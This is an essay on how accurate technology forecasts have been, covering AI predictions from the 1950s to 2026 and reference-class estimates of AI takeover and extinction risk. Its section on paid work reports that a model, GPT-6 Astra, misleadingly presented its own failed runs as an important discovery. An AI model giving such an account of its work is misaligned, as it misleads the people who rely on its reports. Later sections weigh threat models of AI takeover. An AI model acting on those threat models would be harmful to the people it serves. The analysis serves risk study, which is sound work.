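Nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, by weight, to about twice its power, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is eleven more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old pace. Using fuller data, AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Grace mentions several possible causes, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge budget and a chain reaction that works only above a threshold. The bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

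Newcomb's error is therefore less excusable than Rutherford's, since no trend had to break for the Wrights to fly. Some real jumps were also predictable. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at several thousand miles an hour, so anyone who saw that rockets were gaining range faster than aircraft were gaining speed could have expected the jump of 1957. Other jumps, such as the size of the *Great Eastern*, hardly mattered. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, ran at a loss for years, and had no larger successor for about four decades.

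### The dismissals nobody has counted

Almost all of these forecasts were predictions that something would happen. They give some support to the sceptics' claim that promised technologies usually fail to arrive on time, although nobody has separated out the technologies that no one yet knew how to build. Testing the opposing claim, that technologies usually arrive after experts dismiss them, would require a count of dismissals.

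*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the closest thing to a full count, and it covers the years when Newcomb and Rutherford made their dismissals. Fewer than half of the American predictions Wise examined had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, and experts did little better than anyone else. This suggests that people who confidently predicted no change were often wrong in those years. But predicting that people will keep using gas lamps is different from calling the light bulb impossible, so we cannot treat Wise's result as a failure rate for dismissals.

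A few later sets include forecasts that something would *not* happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and got 13 of the 18 right. Their own military list includes four forecasts that a technology would *not* be available by 2020, all from one book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He doubted that laser weapons, electromagnetic guns and battery-powered combat vehicles would be ready, or that military networks would be able to distribute pictures. He was clearly wrong about networks, because by 2020 troops could watch live video from drones. Kott and Perconti did not score the four separately, and four are too few to give an accuracy rate.

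To measure how often dismissals fail, somebody would have to go through old lectures, journals or official reports and record every claim that a technology was impossible or decades away, without first checking whether the technology arrived. Until somebody does this, we cannot say whether the real share of dismissed technologies that arrive is closer to the 7.7% or the 67% in the invented examples.

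## Have forecasters expected too much or too little of AI?

People have been forecasting AI for about seventy years, so sceptics can cite failed promises about AI itself, including several by the field's founders, rather than relying on the example of fusion. But in most of the errors that forecasters have made about AI since 2022, they expected too little of it.

### What the founders promised

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made four forecasts for the next ten years in a November 1957 talk, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published in 1958. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics admired. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world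 chess champion, until 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It searched through chains of logical steps, using rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. But if a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 chains of five steps and 10²⁰ chains of twenty. A computer a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. The theorems the program proved had short proofs, so its success was weak evidence that it could prove theorems that needed long ones.

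Researchers still made bolder promises. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that people would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

The best-known sceptic of the time, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND. He pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. In 1967 a new program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus at chess. He protested, fairly, that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. His broader claim that the methods of the day would stall held up for decades.

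### Two funding collapses

Machine translation was the first field of AI to lose its funding. In 1954 a computer translated about sixty Russian sentences into English in a public demonstration, and one of the organisers expected useful translation within three to five years. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and the government largely stopped funding it.

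Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review AI. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as problems get larger. He also mentioned respected scientists who had written to him expecting machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence by 2000. The council then cut its support for AI to a few universities. John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, which was true, but in 1973 nobody had a general way to avoid it.

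Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years practical automation and the study of the brain would separate, and that the attempt to build generally intelligent machines, which was supposed to connect them, would fade. His forecast was reasonably accurate until about 1998 but a very poor guide to later developments.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also cut AI research in the 1970s, partly out of disappointment and partly because Congress had told the military to fund only research with a clear military use. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from human specialists. One of them worked out which parts a customer's computer order required and saved its owner an estimated $25 million a year. Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason and converse, and DARPA spent about a billion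 dollars on a programme of its own.

The second collapse began in 1987. Expert systems failed on cases their rules did not cover and were expensive to keep up to date. Ordinary workstations caught up with the special computers that AI companies sold, and the market for them, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared. DARPA cut its AI budget again, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing machines that could converse. Minsky, one of the early optimists, had learned from the first collapse and warned of another in 1984.

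These "AI winters" are good evidence that researchers promised too much, but weaker evidence about whether the research would prove useful. In 1986, a year before the second collapse, three researchers popularised backpropagation, the training method behind AlphaGo and today's language models.

### A tournament in 2022

Most early forecasts of AI were remarks by interested people. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts much more carefully in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI or other possible sources of catastrophe, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

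The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and made their last revisions. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others become more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

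By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 short-term questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they report that both groups underestimated AI and that superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
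| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025, when a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42. The typical superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030.

An unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad, as Aird said of Fermi's ten percent, but four unlikely events together look worse. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' figures would give the whole set a probability of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But the outcomes were not independent. All four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so the table is closer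 to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group over all 38 questions. Participants expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The same people, using the same methods, erred in opposite directions about different technologies, which makes it hard to justify applying a single correction to all forecasts.

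### Metaculus's moving date

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, has asked since 2020 when someone will announce the first general AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person, assemble a model car from the instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

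In 2020 the forecasters put this roughly fifty years away. By early 2025 they put it about five years away, and later that year the middle estimate moved out to around 2033. AI researchers' estimates also became shorter. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, and a year later it was 2047.

Between 2020 and 2025, the Metaculus date came closer by much more than a year every year, whereas the expected date for fusion, according to an old joke, recedes by a year every year. A good forecast should not drift so far in one direction, because a forecaster who expects to lower an estimate next year ought to lower it today.

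Still, nobody has announced a system that meets the definition, so these changes don't measure how accurate the forecasts were. They show only that forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late. The partial return to later dates in 2025 suggests that forecasters may have overreacted to ChatGPT. The model car requirement could also delay the official date until long after AI has surpassed people at intellectual work.

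### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most recent scoring of AI forecasts is by the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts and other people's. Many of these forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions.

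| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
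| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted more progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, but his forecast was still far too low. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who expected what those leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

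The mathematics forecast is the closest recent equivalent of Newcomb's. Over a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the survey in December 2024, and their middle estimate was about 28 years too late. Todd himself had given the milestone a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

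Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. If a system's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 12% after two more years. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64%. Scores cannot keep doubling, since they stop at 100%, but early in a test's life doubling has been much closer to what happened.

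Two things probably exaggerate the underestimation. People write new benchmarks to be hard for current systems, so a forecast of 32% can be too low by 68 points but too high by only 32. All of the outcomes also come from one short period of fast progress. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of the same forecasts would have been too high. Still, the direction of the errors is hard to dismiss, because the forecasters registered many of these numbers beforehand.

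Some people did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. Todd estimates 70 to 90%, and notes that the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Many readers took the scenario for science fiction, but it has so far been more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions.

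This may be the weakness of the superforecasters' method. People earn that title mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or so, where expecting little change is usually right. Alexander's rock would score well on such questions too. Expecting little change works badly for a technology that is changing quickly, and we can't see that problem in a forecaster's good record on elections.

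### Benchmarks and paid work

Sceptics can answer that doing well on a benchmark doesn't show that a model can do a job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, describes GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI built at great expense from realistic tasks in many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the need to grade benchmarks quickly, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers.

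So in February 2026 one of its researchers gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. One agent's version of an interactive economic model looked right but gave wrong results. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. A third invented the footnotes when moving a finished article onto the newsletter's website. He thought AI had a 5 to 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of the year, and an even chance by some point between late 2027 and early 2029.

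Epoch AI then turned this into a regular test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October round six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and could "not yet" automate Epoch. The two best models met 65% of the requirements that graders would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix every mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

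In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, even though the two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

A simple sum shows why usefulness can lag so far behind scores. Suppose a task has ten requirements, an AI meets each with the same probability, and one failure makes the result unacceptable. The requirements are unlikely to be independent in practice, but if they were, the AI would succeed as follows:

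| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Most of the improvement in usefulness comes at the end, so an observer who looks only at finished work will see almost no progress for a long time and then a lot in a short time. Epoch AI has seen this happen once, when AI became able to do a chart-making task. Epoch AI then dropped the task from the test and began using AI for that work.

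Freelance work shows a similar pattern at an earlier stage. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, more than six times the earlier rate. Anyone who expected the failure rate to stay at 97% would have been wrong within about a year, although sceptics can still point to the 84% of projects that AI fails.

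Economists have found even less change in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Both figures measure spending on AI rather than anything AI has done. Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, also sees signs that AI is starting to make workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes.

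Furman is more hopeful about the future. In July he told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that perhaps one firm in ten had worked out how to use AI well. Most had barely begun, he said, and some were losing productivity while their staff experimented. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, a large change by historical standards but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

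### Do the two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions?

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, its use at work and its revenue. Most of them were right about economic growth and employment. Todd and the majority of the panel expected no large effects by now, and there have been none.

Forecasters who expected too much of AI mostly predicted that it would replace people in whole occupations, or become generally smarter than them, by a certain date. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that demand for radiologists has risen instead, because each can now handle many more scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's forecast as a miss, along with Elon Musk's that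 AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", so its sample is likely to contain a disproportionate number of failures.

An occupation contains many tasks, and AI must succeed at nearly all of them to replace the people who do them. Forecasters expect too much of AI when they predict the end of an occupation from a high benchmark score. Simon and Newell made the same mistake when they took short proofs as a sign that long ones would follow soon. Forecasters can also expect too little, by predicting low benchmark scores because no occupation has ended.

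Companies also sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, but progress in mathematics suggests that this doesn't explain most of the surprise, and that forecasters were wrong about AI's real ability as well as its scores. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but within a year of doing well on problems with known answers, AI was solving ones that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In mathematics, as in Go, a machine can check whether it has succeeded, which it can't do in much office work.

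In assessing the risk of takeover, the results at Epoch AI matter more than the GDP figures. Like Waymo's cars, current models still need people to step in when a task gets messy, which would hamper an AI trying to take control. Productivity statistics are less reassuring because they depend on how quickly firms change their habits, and a dangerous system would not have to wait for firms to adapt.

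### Can sceptics still cite the AI winters?

The argument that AI researchers have always promised too much, and so are probably doing it again, has lost much of its force. Many forecasts about AI since 2022 have been too low, and in many cases the people who made them knew about the AI winters and were trying not to repeat them. Simon and Newell were also extrapolating from a handful of demonstrations, whereas forecasters in 2025 had several years of measurements and still tended to predict less than the trend implied.

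Sceptics can still point out that expert systems earned real money in the 1980s, a few years before the collapse, so revenue does not rule out another one. A year and a half of fast progress also cannot show that the pace will last. Newport may be right that language models lack something essential. But he would have to say what it is and which tasks the models will be unable to do without it, because the fact that earlier methods stalled no longer makes it likely that language models will.

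None of the scored forecasts is about takeover. The tournament did ask about extinction, and the typical expert put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the typical superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The organisers found no clear relation between how accurate participants had been in the short term and how much long-term risk they saw, so the fact that experts were less wrong about the Olympiad is little reason to favour their extinction forecasts. Likewise, *AI 2027* has an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, and its good record on revenue and programming does not test that part.

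The record should move people who doubt takeover because they think superhuman AI is far away, but many sceptics have other reasons. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important intellectual work by 2100. Despite agreeing on this, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

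## Which class of past events does AI takeover belong to?

The worried and unworried forecasters in that study agreed about how capable AI would become, so they must have disagreed about what it would then do. There is no record of superhuman AI, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for takeover has to borrow one from other events. People have proposed classes as different as religious prophecies of a new world and the arrival of human hunters among the mammoths.

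Every event belongs to many classes, and those classes often have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith's chances look good compared with those of other Englishmen of fifty, but poor compared with those of other people who have tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, which here would be Englishmen of about fifty with tuberculosis, if we had records of enough of them.

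Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a rodeo that a thousand people attend but only ten pay to enter. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

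Roth and Tolbert don't mention it, but we can work out from their figures that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and therefore Alfred paid. We had to look at the details of the case to learn this, because we couldn't have inferred it from any of the three base rates.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects every theory of probability that can guide our decisions. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional, so that Smith has one probability of survival given his age and another given his illness, and the two do not contradict each other. But he concedes that this doesn't tell us which of them to rely on, and an insurer still has to charge Smith a single price.

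According to Roth and Tolbert, the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions of the same kind. If a hospital has two models that disagree about which patients will soon be readmitted, the staff can wait to see what happens to those patients and correct whichever model did worse. A takeover could happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked and corrected this way.

### Where the outside view has worked

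Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman had made this mistake himself while working with a team on a school textbook. In McKinsey Quarterly's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, he recalls asking everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. According to *The outside view*, the expert, who had just guessed about two years himself, said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

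The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure for transport projects, which he described in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The planner collects the cost overruns of similar finished projects and raises the new estimate by enough to cover a chosen share of them. For example, the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh put its basic cost at £255 million. Half of comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth had overrun by more than 57%, which gives these budgets:

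- For an even chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
- For an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

Edinburgh later changed the route, and the single line it opened in 2014 cost £776 million, so even the higher figure was probably too low. Britain has required this kind of forecast for major projects since 2003. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* asks whether it has delivered what its supporters promised, since Kahneman's theory was about honest mistakes and politics also affects public projects.

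Textbooks and tram lines suit the outside view because many similar projects have already finished. The people who planned those projects had similar habits and incentives to the people planning the next one, and forecasters can measure the outcomes in years or pounds. For AI takeover, forecasters have no finished cases and have to decide for themselves what counts as similar.

### Reference class tennis

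In 2010 taw, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, applied the outside view to the singularity, a loose name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. taw classed belief in the singularity with other beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is coming. That class is huge, and by taw's count none of its beliefs has ever come true. taw concluded that the singularity was very unlikely, and thought that even a rough reference class was more reliable than anyone's reasoning about the details.

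The count is open to dispute. Farming and industry each produced a world that earlier people would hardly have recognised, although few people predicted either. taw also grouped the beliefs by what people expected, not why they expected it. A belief in the Last Judgment based on scripture and a belief in superhuman AI based on test results could both be wrong, but the failure of one would be little evidence about the other.

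The economist Robin Hanson had already chosen a different class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he compared the arrival of human-level machines with the two occasions when human growth had suddenly become much faster:

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
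| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The figures for hunters and farmers mainly measure population, while those for industry measure output. If the next change is similar in size, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is faster than his figures imply. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect the whole economy. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry replaced it. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so another change might be overdue.

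Hanson admitted that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but thought it equally foolish to ignore the ones we have. His class is better than taw's because it contains real events with rough measurements, but it has only two well-documented members. He suggested two older ones, from the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but called them very speculative. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Weak Inside View* objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more such shifts, including the evolution of multicellular life.

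Hanson also used these precedents to argue against takeover. The gains from farming and industry had spread fairly widely, so he gave low odds to one AI in a basement seizing the world. Whether that follows depends on which group we compare ourselves to. By his own account, farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population, which was bad for the hunters whose land they wanted. His other reason for optimism is an inside-view argument, and we have to judge it as one rather than as an inference from growth rates. He points out that nobody fears short people will plot to murder tall ones, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. For similar reasons, he thinks robots that are part of our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us.

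Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Forecasters who expected things to go on much as before would have been absurdly wrong about both. He used the comparison to argue that, whatever happens, we will be able to say afterwards which class was the right one, and he did not mean it as a serious forecast. If AI transforms the world from a single laboratory, it will have resembled the origin of life. If growth speeds up everywhere, it will have resembled farming, and if nothing happens, it will have resembled a failed prophecy. Because these resemblances depend on the outcome, they don't help anyone choose a class beforehand.

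Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for everyday tasks. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Yudkowsky compared such cases to drawing balls from a barrel. The past essays are as similar to the next one as they are to each other, and there are many of them, so a forecaster can reasonably ignore a student who insists that this time will be different. But the students' essays give us no reason to ignore arguments about how an AI might improve itself. For questions like that, Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

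Hanson replied that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the argument, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's case than almost anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually do this, but complained that the post had treated further reasoning about details as a way of showing off. More importantly, Hanson argued that the inside and outside views differ only in degree. Both use abstractions to decide what matters about a case. An outside view uses features near the surface that many people have found useful, such as growth rates, while an inside view uses longer chains of inference about hidden features. He asked Yudkowsky what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when they relied on them.

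That is a good challenge, because Yudkowsky's own causal reasoning had once led him to expect nanotechnology by 2010. Others in the discussion defended long-range outside views by pointing out that people had repeatedly feared that coal or oil was about to run out and that growth would stop. Anyone who had ignored the details and expected growth of a few percent a year would have been right. Yudkowsky suspected that they had picked cases in which trends happened to continue, and asked what the method would have predicted about nuclear weapons or the moon landing. The reply was that neither had changed the long-run trend in growth. This is a fair defence of forecasts about growth, but not of forecasts about takeover, which could happen while the economy was growing normally.

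Yudkowsky was right that evidence from essays and shopping does not justify applying the outside view to everything. But the lack of a good reference class doesn't make causal reasoning more reliable. Without one, both methods are weak, so a forecaster should be less confident in either direction.

### Freitas-Groff's attempt to use many classes at once

Instead of defending one class, a forecaster can try a lot of them and see how far apart the answers are. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman AI in 2023, and believed he was the first to do so. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years:

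| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | |
| Governments and companies | | 20% |

The cells measure different things. The 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. The 2.3% is the rate of serious defects in products like cars and medicines, and very few of those defects would kill the owner. The 0.07% is extrapolated from so few deaths that Freitas-Groff calls the fit tenuous. He gives the most weight to the arrival of an intelligent species and the next most to other alleged threats.

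His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. The average is about 4% if he adds the weighted estimates, but about 0.03% if he uses a geometric mean, which gives small numbers more influence. For example, if two classes give 10% and 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. The ordinary average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the two classes is correct but does not know which, while the geometric mean makes more sense for someone who treats both figures as rough estimates of the same risk.

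Freitas-Groff concludes that we should worry about AI more the more we rely on what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of very large animals, and 67% of the genera (groups of related species), died out in the period after humans reached their part of the world. He doesn't use these figures as they stand. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so he also tries dividing by eight, or by the 450 or so species of primate:

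- Humans only: 50%.
- Average great ape: 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%.
- Average primate: 50% ÷ 450 = 0.11%.

If he counts genera instead, he divides 67% by the four genera of great apes and gets about 17%, or 1 in 6, the same as the top of his range. The reference class problem therefore arises even within a single class, because the answer depends on whether a superhuman AI would be like humans or like an average ape.

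In support of dividing, Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence alone does not bring control. But humans gained control through language, accumulated knowledge and technology, and superhuman AI would by definition be better than us at nearly all the intellectual work involved. It would resemble humans more than gorillas in this respect, so dividing by eight seems excessive. On the other hand, people can at least try to design an AI that will not harm them, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like.

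He also had to allow for speed, since the large animals disappeared over tens of thousands of years. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act at the pace of a biological species and cause roughly no extinctions in fifty years. The other half goes to the assumption that its effects would keep pace with its computing, which would make fifty years long enough for all the extinctions. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but much of the estimate therefore depends on a guess.

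For control of resources, the range is 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16% to 26%. These figures estimate the share of resources that AI would end up controlling, whether or not people objected, so we should not read them as the probability of a takeover. They would include work that companies chose to hand to AI, even if the companies were pleased with the result. Freitas-Groff recognises that the class of governments and companies has the same problem. American governments spend about 44% of national income, but they consist of people, and voters have some say in what they do.

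Freitas-Groff thinks reference class tennis is less damaging than its critics suppose, because some classes are more plausible than others and we can learn from trying many of them. The most useful result of his exercise is that it shows which classes a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low figure. People who expect advanced AI to pursue goals of its own will find the comparison with an intelligent species natural, while those who expect it to remain a tool will prefer the comparison with inventions. Most of the disagreement about takeover is over which expectation is right, and we cannot settle that with base rates.

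### Inventions that did not kill everyone

To estimate the danger from inventions, Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for those that someone might reasonably have feared would cause a near-extinction catastrophe. None of them did, but that does not prove that the risk is zero, just as three heads in a row do not prove that a coin has no tails side.

Statisticians deal with this by starting from an assumption and letting the record correct it. Freitas-Groff starts as if he had already seen half a catastrophe and half a harmless invention, which makes the initial estimate 50%. After *n* harmless inventions and no catastrophes, the estimate is

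0.5 / (*n* + 1).

| Harmless inventions | Estimated risk from the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 81 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

Freitas-Groff's figure for a single threatening invention over fifty years is 0.6%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. When he groups similar inventions together, he gets 5%, which corresponds to nine. The second estimate is eight times the first, although both use the same history. The result also depends on the starting assumption. Another standard choice is to start as if one whole catastrophe and one whole harmless invention had already been seen, in which case 81 harmless inventions would give 1 in 83, or 1.2%. Freitas-Groff thinks the result should perhaps serve as an upper limit, because it ignores other evidence, such as humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

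A deeper difficulty is that if one of the 81 inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Suppose each had carried a 10% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving all of them would have been about 1 in 5,000, but any survivors would see the same perfect record that we do. Some philosophers say that survivors learn nothing from such a record, because they could not have observed any other. Others compare them to a prisoner who survives a firing squad and has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

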